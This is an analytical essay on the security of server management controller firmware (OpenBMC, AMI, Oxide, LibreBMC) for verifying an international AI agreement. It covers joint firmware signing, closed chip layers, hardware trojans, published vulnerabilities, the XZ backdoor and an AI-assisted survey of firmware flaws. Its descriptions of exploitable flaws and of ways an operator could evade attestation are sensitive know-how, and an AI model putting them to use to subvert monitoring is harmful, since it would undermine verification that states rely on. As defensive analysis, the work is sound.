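Requiring more of the signers to agree makes a secret image harder to approve but a fix easier to block. If *k* of *n* signers must agree, *k* of them can approve a secret image and *n* − *k* + 1 can block a fix. Under a two-of-two rule, approving a secret image takes both signers, but either one can block a fix. Under a two-of-three rule, it takes two signers to do either. Requiring all three signatures would make a secret image harder still to approve, but any one signer could then block every update.

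The two-of-three arrangement seems the best of the four, provided that both states regard the third signer as neutral. If one state controlled the third signer, it could approve firmware on its own. The states could reduce this risk by recording every signature in a log that all three signers can read, and treating a server as non-compliant if its firmware is missing from the log.

Existing hardware could support part of this. Under OCP's ownership-transfer specification, a device can require signatures from both its vendor and its owner, so a vendor in the inspecting state and an owner in the monitored state would each have a veto. But the vendor can remove the owner's keys during a repair, unless it built in a way for the owner to disable that ability. When several parties must agree on firmware, Hillier and Zhang suggest settling the matter in the signing service, before a signature reaches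 the device. OpenTitan's draft similarly lets an owner keep its main key offline and require several people's approval to use it.

A signing service of this kind would work with ordinary BMC chips, because the chip would still check one signature from one key. But the states would have to use it for the first key in the chain. If they jointly signed the kernel while the operator alone signed the first boot loader, the operator could write a boot loader that skipped the joint check. On the AST2600, they would also have to fill or lock any empty key slots, since the operator could use one to regain control of the machine. Inspectors would need to be present during this setup, because the OCP scheme accepts the first owner key that anyone installs.

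### Old versions, lost keys and urgent fixes

An operator can recover from a bad release even with rollback protection, which blocks a return to older firmware. The states can rebuild the last approved source with a higher version number and sign it again. They could also wait to raise a device's minimum version until both have examined the new release. Either way, the older code would keep its known flaws, so the states would go back to it only if the new release proved worse.

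Under Hillier and Zhang's approach, the owner chooses the minimum firmware version, which resets to the vendor's baseline when a device changes hands. This is convenient for a second-hand buyer, but a monitored state could transfer a server between its own agencies and then install an old version with a known flaw. Joint control of the locking key would prevent this, since neither state could start a transfer alone.

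A secure device must be able to revoke a stolen key and reject firmware signed with it, and the Open Compute Project (OCP) requires this in its secure boot document. But a state that could revoke keys on its own could leave the other's data centres unable to install any firmware, permanently if the revocation is recorded in memory that can be written only once. Revocation should therefore need the same signatures as firmware. That works for a stolen key, but in the two-of-two arrangement a state that has lost its key can't sign the order to replace it. With two of three, the other two signers can replace it. The OCP specification handles lost keys through the vendor's repair override, which would restore the vendor control that the states were trying to end.

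Urgent fixes are the hardest problem for joint signing. IBM (2026) announced in August that the process that updates OpenBMC on its Power10 servers had a flaw, and told customers to install a corrected version. If two governments had needed to approve that version, the servers would have stayed vulnerable while the governments' experts read it. The inspecting state might also delay approval on purpose if its intelligence agencies wanted to use the flaw.

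The inspecting state would also have a reason not to delay the fix. The IBM flaw let someone with an administrator's login run code of their choice on the BMC, and the monitored state's operator has such a login. Until the fix was installed, the operator might be able to run code that neither state had signed, which would weaken the inspecting state's own safeguard. Meanwhile, the operator could restrict access to the BMC's management interface, as IBM advised, but this protects only against outsiders and not against the operator.

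The states could also agree on a deadline. If the inspecting state had not raised a specific objection within, say, three days, the neutral body could add the second signature. Reproducible builds would let all three confirm that the new image differed from the approved one only by the published fix. A small correction to one service might take a day or two to review, while a new kernel could take months.

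A more permissive rule would let the monitored state install an emergency fix with only its own signature. Attestation would reveal the change, and the servers would count as unverified until the others had signed. This would protect the data centre faster, but the other parties could only detect unapproved firmware, not block it. In the few days before they signed, the operator could run anything it liked on the BMC, and the BMC could alter the host in ways that last after the approved firmware returns. The inspecting state might accept that for a few servers at a time, but probably not for a whole data centre at once.

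## What stays closed underneath open firmware?

If two states agreed on who signs a server's OpenBMC image, their agreement would cover only one layer of the machine. The image runs on a chip whose boot ROM they cannot read, and it may contain precompiled files. Other chips on the board run their own firmware, and some can ignore the BMC or send it false data.

| Layer | Who usually makes it | What is public | What it could do |
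|---|---|---|---|
| BMC chip and boot ROM | A chip designer and a separate factory | At most a security block such as Caliptra | Run hidden code before OpenBMC, or open the BMC's memory to the host |
| BMC memory setup | The chip designer and its suppliers | The code that loads it, but not the setup program | Stop the BMC from starting, and perhaps corrupt its memory |
| Programmable logic | The board's maker | Rarely anything | Block or imitate power and reset signals |
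| Power controllers | Specialist chipmakers | Rarely the firmware | Crash or damage a processor, or give false power readings |
| Network card | NVIDIA, Intel, Broadcom and others | Rarely the firmware | Copy host memory, or drop the BMC's traffic on a shared port |
| Host boot firmware | The server maker and firmware suppliers | Open versions for a few boards | Control the host before its operating system starts |
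| Processor firmware and microcode | AMD or Intel | Compiled files only | Change how the processor starts and carries out instructions |
| GPU firmware | The GPU's maker, usually NVIDIA | Compiled files only | Control the GPU and falsify its readings |

### The BMC chip

ASPEED has 70% of the world market for BMC chips, according to the Taipei Times (2024). It designs the chips but does not manufacture them. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that TSMC would make the AST2700 with its 12-nanometre technology and that volume production would begin in early 2026. Auditors therefore have to consider two companies, both Taiwanese. If China were one of the two states, it might not accept either company as neutral.

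A hidden function in the boot ROM could alter everything that runs after it, and testing OpenBMC in an emulator would not reveal it. QEMU's *Virtual Boot ROM for NPCM and ASPEED SoCs* provides simple substitutes for the boot ROMs of ASPEED and Nuvoton chips, so starting an image there does not test the code in the real chip.

ASPEED's newer chips are partly open. CybersecAsia reports that the AST2700 and its companion chips have adopted Caliptra, the root of trust with a public design. An auditor would still have to check that a given board uses it. An ASPEED engineer's patch for the U-Boot boot loader lists the settings that the AST2700 reads when it starts (Chen (2026), in *[PATCH v3 5/5] ram*). Judging by their names, one disables Caliptra, another enables secure boot, and several disable debugging features. Two boards with the same chip and OpenBMC image could therefore have quite different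 protection.

### Compiled files inside an open image

Before a BMC can use its main memory, it has to adjust the timing of the signals to the memory chips, a process called training. On the AST2700, Chen's code shows roughly how this works:

1. A first boot loader starts on a small processor inside the chip.
2. It finds the training files in the firmware image and copies them into the circuit that connects the chip to its memory.
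3. That circuit runs them and adjusts its timing.
4. U-Boot starts on the main processor and finds the memory ready.

Anyone can read the code that copies the training files, but the files themselves are compiled programs. The same list includes a file for the display output and another that, from its name, seems to be for the host's boot firmware. ASPEED calls these files essential for hardware setup, Caliptra and system startup in its public collection of them. It refers questions about licence terms to its documentation or support staff.

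These files limit what a reproducible build can prove. If engineers in two states build the same OpenBMC commit for an AST2700 board, both builds copy in the same training files from ASPEED, so the hashes can match even if one of those files contains a backdoor. Outsiders can't easily judge how much harm a training program could do, beyond preventing the BMC from starting. ASPEED and its suppliers could settle the question by showing the source code to laboratories from both states.

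### The chips around the BMC

Most server boards have a programmable logic chip, which the board's maker configures to switch on the power supplies in the right order and pass on reset signals. When an administrator restarts a host through OpenBMC, the last step is a change in an electrical signal, which on many boards passes through this chip. A malicious configuration could block the signal, or restart the host without any command from the BMC, in which case OpenBMC's record of commands would show nothing unusual. According to CybersecAsia, ASPEED has begun to combine such logic with management functions in one of the AST2700's companion chips, so future boards may separate the two less.

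Power controllers set the voltage that each processor receives. *PMFault* (Chen and Oswald) describes attacks that send commands to these controllers through the management hardware of a Supermicro board. Lowering the voltage caused calculation errors inside an SGX enclave, and raising it permanently damaged processors. A controller with hostile firmware could change the voltage without being sent a command. It could also understate the server's power consumption, and OpenBMC would pass the false reading on to inspectors as genuine.

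A network card can read and write the host's memory directly to move data quickly. The host can restrict the card to certain areas of memory, but only if the host's firmware and operating system set the limits correctly. When the BMC shares a network port with the host, the BMC's traffic also goes through the card. Encryption would keep the card's firmware from reading or altering an attestation report, though the firmware could still delay or discard it.

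### The host's firmware and the GPUs

Open firmware for the host has advanced too. In May 2026 the Polish company 3mdeb released its Dasharo boot firmware for a Gigabyte server board with AMD's EPYC "Turin" processors (3mdeb, *Gigabyte MZ33-AR1 Dasharo v0.9.0 Released*, 2026). The release combines coreboot with openSIL, AMD's open-source code for setting up a processor. AMD intends openSIL to replace AGESA, the closed code that prepares the processor's cores, chipset and memory (Tom's Hardware, *AMD Open System Firmware to Replace AGESA On Server, Client CPUs*, 2023). The Dasharo firmware supports secure boot and measured boot but is for evaluation only (Dasharo, 2026).

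In an AMD processor, a small security processor starts before the main cores, using firmware that AMD distributes in compiled form. 3mdeb's *AMD PSP blob analysis on Gigabyte MZ33-AR1 Turin system* (2025) reports that the files AMD had published were not enough to start the main cores, so the engineers had to insert coreboot into Gigabyte's firmware image to get the board running. The 2026 release can produce a parts list of the closed AMD files, so an auditor can at least identify what remains unreadable.

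On a desktop board, 3mdeb's firmware contained 79.1% less closed code than the manufacturer's, according to 3DM's *首款AMD锐龙 AM5开源固件发布* (2026). That percentage is a poor measure of how much control the closed part has, because the remaining fifth of the closed code includes the security processor's firmware, which runs before everything the auditor can read.

Operators could also install new AMD servers months before an auditor could begin reading their setup code. AMD planned to make openSIL ready for production with its Zen 6 processors and to publish the code a quarter after the hardware, according to Phoronix's *AMD Reveals Latest Plans For Open-Source openSIL With Replacing AGESA*. Wccftech's *AMD Confirms openSIL Support For Zen 6 Ryzen “Medusa” CPUs* reported that AMD confirmed the plan in October 2025 for its EPYC "Venice" server processors.

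Microcode is deeper still, inside the processor cores. It can change what an instruction does, so a program running on the same processor could not reliably detect a malicious change. coreboot's *AMD firmware_binaries Repository* describes AMD's processor firmware files as proprietary and precompiled. The repository's licence is simpler than AMD's earlier terms, which makes the files easier to redistribute, but it does not help anyone read the code.

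The GPUs matter most to an AI agreement because they do the work that the agreement would limit. Many NVIDIA GPUs contain a separate processor that handles their setup and management, and NVIDIA's *Chapter 27. GSP Firmware* explains that its firmware comes with the driver. Outsiders get this firmware only as compiled files. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* puts their size at 62 megabytes for three generations of consumer cards. The BMC in a GPU server runs programs that manage the GPUs and monitor the links between them, as Singh describes for NVIDIA's version of OpenBMC. Those programs get much of their data from the GPUs. If GPU firmware reported half the true level of activity, OpenBMC could work as intended and still give the inspecting state a false figure.

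### Pantsdown: an open door in the chip

In January 2019, five engineers, including Andrew Jeffery and Stewart Smith, disclosed that the host could read and change the memory of BMCs with ASPEED's AST2400 and AST2500 chips. They nicknamed the flaw, CVE-2019-6260, "Pantsdown". Their account, *CVE-2019-6260* (2019), traces it to several bridges, circuits that link the BMC's memory to connections the host can use. ASPEED had included them so that engineers could repair a BMC during development or run its hardware from the host when it had no firmware. Several were on by default whenever the chip started.

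The flaw affected OpenBMC as well as AMI's and Supermicro's firmware. Anyone with administrator rights on the host could copy or replace the BMC's firmware without logging in to the BMC, or disable the BMC until someone cut the server's power. *CVE-2019-6260* (2019), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10. In an AI agreement, the monitored state operates the servers, so it already has administrator rights on the host. On an affected board, it could have replaced jointly approved firmware, and without secure boot the BMC would have started the replacement.

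Reynolds (2019), in *[Security Advisory] CVE 2019-6260*, announced to developers that OpenBMC's security team had published an advisory. The project also added a boot-loader change that turns the bridges off, but each board's maintainers had to opt in because some boards relied on the bridges for legitimate work. On IBM's OpenPOWER systems, engineers also had to change the host's firmware.

Closing the bridges had side effects. The obvious switch for one bridge stopped the host from writing to the BMC's memory but not from reading it. To block reading too, engineers had to give up the host's control over some serial ports and other functions. A developer on the OpenBMC mailing list found that a tool for installing BMC firmware no longer worked because it depended on a bridge that OpenBMC had disabled. Some kinds of BMC restart also reopened the bridges until the firmware closed them again,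 which left a short time for an attack.

Other operators had to wait for their suppliers. *Cloudflare's approach to handling BMC vulnerabilities*, by Chamorro and Weekly, reports that some firmware versions on the company's Quanta servers had the fix and others did not. Quanta supplied a patch, and Cloudflare found no sign of malicious activity in its logs. The experience was one reason Cloudflare adopted OpenBMC, which would let it install such fixes sooner.

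A reader of OpenBMC's source code before 2019 would have found no backdoor, because the danger came from missing instructions to turn off the bridges between the host and the BMC's memory. The bridges appeared in ASPEED's programming guide, but a reader had to know about them to notice the omission. Auditors of open firmware therefore need the chip's complete manual, and they should try to reach the BMC's memory from the host of a real server.

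### A published design and a finished chip

Even if a chip's design were completely public, the manufactured chip might not match it. Engineers at a chipmaker use commercial software to turn code such as Caliptra's into a layout of transistors and wires, and a factory makes the chip from that layout. Somebody at the chipmaker or the factory could add a few transistors. Two states can compare firmware images by their hashes, but they can't compare physical chips this way.

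Inspectors can compare a chip with its layout instead. They remove the packaging, strip away the chip's layers, photograph them with an electron microscope and use software to look for differences. Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested the method on four chips. One group made 40 small changes to the layout files, and another found 37 of them by comparing the files with the chips. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, which had the finest structures of the four, and the AST2700's structures are even finer.

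The test was also easier than a typical inspection because the inspectors had the layout files, which chipmakers and factories normally keep secret. Without these files, inspectors could only compare chips with one another, which would not reveal a change the factory had made to all of them.

Some changes to a chip don't appear in its wiring. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013), in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, showed how to weaken a random number generator based on Intel's by changing the chemical treatment of a few transistors. Sugawara and colleagues (2014), in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, made such changes visible under an electron microscope, so a laboratory can look for them, but this takes extra work.

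The main drawback of inspection may be that it destroys the chip, so inspectors can test only a sample. Sampling works well if the factory altered every chip, but badly if the operator swapped only a few. If 100 of a site's 10,000 BMCs had altered chips, a random sample of 100 would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of including at least one. Inspectors would have to destroy about 300 chips to raise that chance to 95%. If only ten chips were altered, a sample of 100 would have about a 10% chance of including one, and the laboratory would still have to notice the alteration. Replaceable DC-SCM cards would make sampling cheaper.

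### A smaller controller

Oxide, an American company that sells complete racks of servers, avoids some of these problems by leaving out the BMC. Cantrill (2026), its co-founder, describes the replacement as an ordinary microcontroller running Hubris, a small operating system that Oxide wrote and published. A second microcontroller checks the first and replaces the Trusted Platform Module. Cantrill explains in a company video that the main microcontroller monitors temperatures and similar conditions, controls the power, provides a text console and does little else. It has no user accounts.

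An auditor would have much less code to read than with OpenBMC. Cantrill also objects that an ordinary BMC must train its own memory before the host can train the memory that customers care about. A microcontroller with built-in memory doesn't need that step or the closed file that performs it.

The owner loses convenience and choice. Cantrill's list of functions doesn't include the graphical console or the virtual discs that administrators use to reinstall a remote server. An operator also can't fit the controller to an existing GPU server, because Oxide designed its own boards around it. Techstrong TV's *Who wants Oxide Computer and Why?* reports unexpectedly strong interest from AI companies, which liked the attestation. It also acknowledges that open code doesn't entirely remove the risk of depending on one supplier.

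Oxide's servers also contain closed chips, and the company says it has developed none of its own silicon. In 2021 Laura Abbott, an engineer at Oxide, reported that an undocumented part of the servers' second microcontroller, an NXP chip, could change how the chip's closed boot ROM behaved. According to an Oxide design note, there is little reason to trust the host processor's reset logic or its firmware's commands for undoing an earlier configuration. Oxide's engineers chose a way of starting the host that relies on neither, but they could not remove the processor's own firmware.

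### A controller on a reprogrammable chip

LibreBMC replaces the closed BMC chip with a public design that runs on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic the user can configure after manufacture. In the OpenPOWER Foundation's *libreBMC*, engineers put Microwatt, an open processor design, on an FPGA card that follows DC-SCM, ran OpenBMC on it, and used it to manage an IBM POWER9 server. Takken (2022), presenting the project for IBM, reported that the server started and was fully operational, and argued that owners could repair flaws in the BMC's hardware without replacing it.

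An FPGA also makes a hidden attack harder to plan, because nobody at the factory knows which part of the chip will later hold the BMC's processor or its keys. But anyone who can repair the hardware can also alter it, so the states would have to verify the FPGA's configuration file as carefully as the firmware.

That file also has to be trusted. The Linux Foundation's *OpenPOWER Foundation to showcase LibreBMC, a fully open-source POWER-based BMC* promised an open-source stack that included the tools, but the project's instructions require Vivado, the FPGA maker's own design software. Vivado's source code is closed, so it could secretly alter what it builds, as Thompson's dishonest compiler did.

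Performance is the more immediate loss. Fan control could occupy 60% to 80% of LibreBMC's processor, mostly because software did work that dedicated circuits normally do. The engineers also had to cut and rewire connections on the card, and used it without a root of trust. They called the result a proof of concept and warned against treating the code as ready for production. According to Raptor Engineering, Kestrel, a similar project, had to limit control of the host to a text console on its test board because the FPGA was too small for more. Managing a large GPU server would be far more demanding for either.

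### Disconnecting the management port

The simplest measure is to unplug the BMC's network cable. Outsiders could then no longer reach the BMC directly, and a foreign vendor could not send it commands. But the operator would lose remote power control, the remote console and the means to repair a server that won't start. Staff would have to walk to the machine instead, which would be expensive in a data centre with thousands of servers. Cloudflare chose a compromise in which its management networks can be reached only from within each data centre, through controlled access points. Chamorro and Weekly add that Cloudflare limits which programs on the host can call the BMC.

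The BMC keeps running after its network cable is unplugged. On boards where it can share the host's network socket, it may still be able to reach the network that way, and an intruder on the host can still reach it through the host, as with iLOBleed. The BMC can also still control the host. NVIDIA's researchers used a BMC to write directly to the flash chip containing a host's boot firmware and turned off the host's secure boot. Malicious firmware already on a disconnected BMC could do the same on a date set in advance.

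In an agreement between two states, a sealed port would give the monitored state some protection against foreign sabotage. But the inspecting state would no longer receive attestation reports or power readings from the BMC over the network, so it would need monitoring devices that don't rely on the BMC.

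## Does publishing the code bring flaws and backdoors to light?

Publishing source code lets outsiders look for flaws, but doesn't ensure that anyone looks or that reported flaws get fixed. OpenBMC's public code has contained flaws as serious as those in closed BMC firmware. Researchers have also found many flaws in closed firmware without its source code, and AI has made that work much faster. Open code has a clearer advantage when two states suspect sabotage, because they can trace who wrote the faulty lines and fix the code without the vendor.

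### What researchers found in OpenBMC

In 2021 Google's security researchers found a flaw in OpenBMC that let an outsider take full control of a BMC without a valid login. Intruder's *CVE 2021 39296* rates the flaw 10 out of 10 on the industry's usual severity scale. (CVE numbers refer to entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities.) OpenBMC's developers made five code changes to fix it, according to Moore's August 2026 conference presentation, *Lights Out*.

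China's national vulnerability database listed the flaw on 9 September 2021, and IBM announced a fix for its own version of OpenBMC 12 weeks later, according to dates in Vulners' *NCSC 2023 0092*. Russia's database listed it only in February 2023. Such delays are riskier with open code, because attackers can learn from a published fix what to look for on unpatched servers.

A more recent case shows that a fix can spread slowly even when a developer writes it quickly. A pseudonymous researcher, binreaper (2026), read more than 35 source files of bmcweb, OpenBMC's web server, and noted about 50 possible problems. Four seemed serious enough to report, and the researcher sent them to the project's security team on 23 February 2026. Three could stop the web server from working, and one concerned logins. The four had severity scores from 6.8 to 7.5.

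A developer drafted the first fix within a day. It stayed in private review until 21 April, 57 days after the report, when the project merged it along with a fix for a second flaw. The other two flaws were still open on 14 May, 80 days after the report. On 10 April, developers had changed the function that contained the login flaw, but for an unrelated reason. An auditor who knew about the report could easily have mistaken that change for the fix.

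OpenBMC published an advisory for only one of the two fixes, and the maintainer Ed Tanous told binreaper that he did not expect it to get a CVE number. Many companies rely on CVE numbers to learn what to patch. More than three weeks after the advisory, the main vulnerability databases had not listed it, and Intel was still offering firmware from January that lacked the fix. Intel's reward programme rejected binreaper's report on that firmware because the flaw came from an open-source project. Binreaper had hoped for up to $15,000 and is telling one side of a dispute, but anyone can check the dates of the fixes in the public change history.

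IBM disclosed at least four flaws in its version of OpenBMC in 2026. According to IBM's *This Power System update is being released to address CVE-2026-7868* (2026), one of them, which IBM scored 6.5, could give a user with a read-only account administrator rights. Under an AI agreement, a monitored state might well give inspectors read-only accounts to check temperatures and firmware versions. With this flaw, the inspectors could have taken control of the servers.

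The other three vary in seriousness. IBM's *This Power System update is being released to address CVE-2026-7254* describes a flaw, scored 5.3, that lets outsiders disrupt the BMC's web interface. IBM's *This Power System update is being released to address CVE-2026-8058* describes one, scored 4.5, that leaves a password in a log administrators can read. The flaw in the update process that IBM disclosed in August scored 6.8. IBM told customers which firmware versions to install, but its bulletin on the read-only accounts does not identify the faulty code, so the maintainer of another fork could not use it to tell whether their own firmware had the same flaw.

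On 15 September 2026 runZero, the security company that HD Moore co-founded, disclosed critical flaws in how OpenBMC handles IPMI. The flaws involve bypassing authentication and gaining higher privileges, according to todb (2026) in *Lights Out*. After Moore's presentation in August, TechSpot had reported that flaws in the IPMI login process affected OpenBMC and the systems H3C and NVIDIA derived from it, as well as closed firmware from HPE and Supermicro.

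The OpenBMC flaws had probably been in the public code for years, since companies that copied the code seem to have copied the flaws too. Google's 2021 discovery involved the same login process, so developers had a good reason to re-examine that code.

Kerner (2026) reports in *Out of band, out of mind* that most of the vulnerabilities Moore had found in open and closed firmware remained unpatched as of 10 August. Auditors should treat H3C's and NVIDIA's derivatives as vulnerable until each company names a corrected version, and should then check that the servers are running it.

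### What researchers found in closed firmware

NVIDIA's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in AMI's closed firmware and wrote nine working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. One flaw let an attacker take control without logging in. The firmware also lacked several standard protections that make programming errors harder to exploit. NVIDIA reports that AMI patched the flaws and coordinated the fixes with its customers.

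A later flaw in AMI's firmware, CVE-2024-54085, also has a severity score of 10. On 25 June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers have used. According to Moore, it was the first BMC flaw on that list. Many companies use AMI's firmware, including Gigabyte, Huawei and Supermicro. TechSpot's *Critical flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware puts thousands of servers at risk* reported that some of the affected vendors had issued patches. After AMI corrects the code, each server maker has to adopt the correction and send it to customers, so closed firmware has much the same delay as OpenBMC's forks.

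Closed source code doesn't always stay secret. AMI's source code leaked in 2021, according to Moore's history of BMC research. After a leak, criminals and intelligence agencies may be able to study code that the vendor's customers have never seen. In December 2022 the security company Eclypsium reported three vulnerabilities in AMI firmware that more than a dozen companies used, according to runZero's *Latest AMI MegaRAC BMC vulnerabilities*.

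Some flaws affect the check on firmware signatures. Eclypsium's *OpenBMC Security in Practice* (2025) lists three on one Supermicro motherboard, one of which let altered firmware pass. Even if two states had agreed on who could sign firmware for that board, someone could still have installed an image that no signer had approved. Another Supermicro flaw had a severity score of 9.8 and became public while the company was still testing a fix, according to runZero's *Latest Supermicro BMC vulnerabilities*.

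Eclypsium lists the three signature-related flaws under Supermicro's version of OpenBMC. Forks of OpenBMC can contain private code, so auditors can't always classify a product as simply open or closed.

Flaws in closed firmware continue to appear. In April, Help Net Security's *Cisco IMC auth bypass vulnerability allows attackers to alter user passwords (CVE-2026-20093)* (2026) reported an authentication flaw in Cisco's management controller. Cisco had issued an update, and customers had to install it because there was no workaround.

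### AI reads 282 firmware versions

NVIDIA's team had examined one firmware package. For his August 2026 presentation, Moore used AI language models to examine 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors. Some of these companies make power equipment or remote consoles rather than BMCs. The work proceeded roughly as follows:

1. Moore collected the firmware and unpacked it with standard tools. In 168 cases, covering 33 of the vendors, he obtained a complete file system without needing any secret keys.
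2. A decompiler, which turns compiled programs back into approximate source code, produced 1,897 modules for the models to read.
3. The models suggested possible flaws, or leads. Moore had several models read the same module, because agreement between them helped to filter out false leads.
4. He tried to disprove each lead. Six complete firmware images ran on a simulated BMC, and individual programs from 69 firmware versions ran in emulators.
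5. He tested surviving leads on real hardware, using nine physical servers.

The study produced 123 confirmed findings across 31 vendors, of which nine were critical and 14 were high in severity. H3C and Dell had 12 each, Huawei and Supermicro nine each, and HPE eight. An attacker needs a valid login to exploit most of the flaws. Moore drafted 35 advisories for eight vendors. According to runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research*, the company will publish technical details of each flaw when its disclosure process ends.

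In one month the models processed 38 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Moore's breakdown shows where they went:

| Task | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement at scale | 18.8 billion | 50% |
| Materials and notes | 5.7 billion | 15% |
| Reproducing flaws and emulating devices | 5.4 billion | 14% |
| Drafting advisories | 3.9 billion | 10% |
| Developing exploits | 2.3 billion | 6% |
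| Unpacking and analysing firmware | 1.9 billion | 5% |

Unpacking and analysis used only about 7 million tokens per firmware version. Moore considers sorting and investigating the leads to be the main effort. At one point he had 620 leads, and he recorded 396 failed experiments. A government that copied his method would still need engineers and test servers to check which of the models' suggestions were true.

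It would also need more than one model. Moore gave eight models the same module from an older version of HPE's firmware and tracked which of 12 known issues each one found. All eight found six of the issues, but two others were each found by only one model. Moore also checked whether the models exaggerated flaws or described safety checks that the code did not contain, and he advises rating severity by hand.

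Moore's results weaken one argument for open firmware. An inspecting state no longer needs the vendor's cooperation to search closed firmware for flaws on a large scale, if it can get a readable copy. Vendors can still prevent this with encryption, and some unencrypted firmware is awkward to analyse. HPE's firmware was a single 24-megabyte program with no file system, and Moore had to rebuild its structure before the decompiler would work.

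The same models can read open code more easily because they don't have to unpack or decompile it, and the developers' comments and change history help to explain what each function should do. The reviewer can also correct the code, rebuild the image and test the result, which isn't practical with a decompiled program. The OpenBMC flaws show that these advantages help little until someone reviews the code. A state that wanted to rely on OpenBMC could pay for a review and repeat it with each new release.

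In a joint audit, each state would want to use its own models, because it could not rule out that the other side had trained its models to overlook a particular piece of code.

### Why the number of flaws doesn't show which firmware is safer

Eclypsium's paper lists six published vulnerabilities in upstream OpenBMC from 2020 to 2024, while NVIDIA found 18 in a single AMI image. It would be easy to conclude that the open firmware was three times as safe. But the number of known flaws depends on how hard people have looked:

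`known flaws = actual flaws × share found and published`

Suppose researchers have published 30% of the 100 flaws in firmware A and 5% of the 300 flaws in firmware B. The public record would list 30 flaws in A and 15 in B, so A would look twice as bad even though it had a third as many flaws.

Companies and projects also count flaws differently. Binreaper's report led to two fixes but only one advisory and no CVE number, so a count of CVE numbers in mid-May would have missed both fixes. NVIDIA issued its own CVE numbers alongside AMI's, so anyone adding up both companies' lists could count the same flaw twice.

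Moore's survey of devices on corporate networks gives another example. Of about 130,000 management devices, 8.3% had a previously known flaw that an attacker could easily use without a login. The share rose to 29.2% when Moore included his new findings, although the devices were no less secure than before.

Severity and speed of repair don't separate open from closed firmware either:

| Firmware | Source code | Flaws | Severity | Repair |
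|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBMC 2.9 | Open | 1 | 10 | IBM's fix came 12 weeks after the public listing |
| bmcweb | Open | 4 | 6.8 to 7.5 | Two fixed after 57 days, two still open after 80 |
| AMI, in NVIDIA's review | Closed | 18 | Included control without a login | AMI patched them |
| AMI, CVE-2024-54085 | Closed | 1 | 10 | Some server makers had patches, but attackers also used the flaw |
| Supermicro, CVE-2024-36435 | Closed | 1 | 9.8 | Fix still in testing when the flaw became public |

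Auditors can better estimate how many flaws remain by having two teams review the same firmware separately. If the first team finds *a* flaws, the second finds *b*, and both find *c* of the same flaws, the total is roughly *a* × *b* ÷ *c*. For example, if the teams find 20 and 15 flaws with 10 in common, the estimated total is 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain.

This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Moore's comparison of models suggests that neither is true of AI reviewers, since all eight found the same six issues and most missed the same two. Two teams using similar models would find many of the same flaws and underestimate how many they had missed.

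### Eclypsium's comparison and AMI

Eclypsium's 2025 paper compares upstream OpenBMC with firmware from Intel, Dell, Supermicro and AMI, and recommends AMI's MegaRAC OneTree as the optimal solution. Eclypsium says it worked closely with AMI on the analysis. AMI (2025) promoted the result as a new study by Eclypsium without mentioning its own part, and invited readers to download a product datasheet.

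A buyer should read the recommendation as the result of a collaboration with AMI, the company it favors. None of this shows that AMI paid for the paper, and Eclypsium has also disclosed serious flaws in AMI's products.

The evidence for it is also weak. Eclypsium associates up to 2,844 published vulnerabilities with the Linux kernels in upstream OpenBMC and up to 1,320 with AMI's. The counts include every published vulnerability for a given kernel version, and Eclypsium acknowledges that they ignore fixes developers have copied into older versions. AMI complains that some of the flaws counted against its product were already fixed. The counts also don't consistently rise with a kernel's age, since Intel's from 2017 has a lower count than Supermicro's from 2021.

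For upstream, Eclypsium looked at kernels for HPE hardware, IBM hardware and the Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer. The IBM kernel dated from 2018. AMI's product did no better than upstream on the two other components Eclypsium examined. AMI and upstream used the same version of OpenSSL, an encryption library, which had two known vulnerabilities. AMI's version of BusyBox, a set of basic Linux programs, had four known vulnerabilities. Upstream had a newer version, which Eclypsium marked as unstable.

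Eclypsium suggests the date of the latest official release as a simple measure of maintenance. Upstream OpenBMC's latest release was from May 2023, and AMI's was from January 2025. But OpenBMC's developers had stopped following their release process by then, so the older date does not mean that they had stopped fixing the code.

The paper's more useful advice is to keep a software bill of materials, which lists every component in a firmware image and its version. When someone discloses a flaw in a component, an auditor can use the list to find servers that may be affected, but still has to check whether the vendor has already fixed the flaw in its copy.

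### Accident or backdoor?

Almost all the flaws above look like ordinary mistakes, but rival states would also worry about deliberately planted ones. The best-known recent example in open-source software is the backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of data compression tools found on most Linux systems.

Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to XZ Utils in 2021, gradually earned the trust of its overworked maintainer, and became a maintainer too. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions containing a backdoor that would let the holder of a secret key run commands remotely on some Linux systems. Jia Tan disguised the malicious program as test data in the public repository, but included the script that activated it only in the release archives that most people download. Someone reading the repository would therefore not have seen the complete attack.

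Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor while investigating why remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. He announced it on 29 March 2024, before the affected versions had reached most users. Freund could trace the delay to its cause because he could read the code, and other developers then used the public history to examine everything else Jia Tan had contributed. But ordinary review had missed the backdoor, and its discovery depended on one engineer being curious about a small delay.

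OpenBMC could be vulnerable to the same approach. An intelligence agency could pay someone to do useful work on the project for years. OpenBMC's rules for contributors make a false identity harder, but not impossible, to maintain. Its images also include many outside programs that OpenBMC's own reviewers don't examine line by line. Reproducible builds would not necessarily help, because two states building from the same poisoned archive would produce the same poisoned image. The states could have detected the extra XZ script by comparing the release archive with the repository.

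The XZ backdoor was clearly deliberate, because its author had hidden it and only the holder of a particular secret key could use it. An attacker who wanted to be able to deny responsibility would choose a flaw that looked like a mistake, such as a missing check in a login process. But anyone else who found the flaw could use it too.

Some of Moore's findings could be either mistakes or deliberate backdoors. He reports a built-in key with full administrator rights in a release of openUBMC, the Chinese open firmware project, and rates the risk as high. In Dell's firmware he found a fallback encryption key with a developers' note to remove it before release. The note suggests that somebody forgot to remove the key, but a saboteur could have written the same note. The number of findings does not settle whether the flaws were deliberate, as H3C, a Chinese company, and Dell, an American one, had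 12 each.

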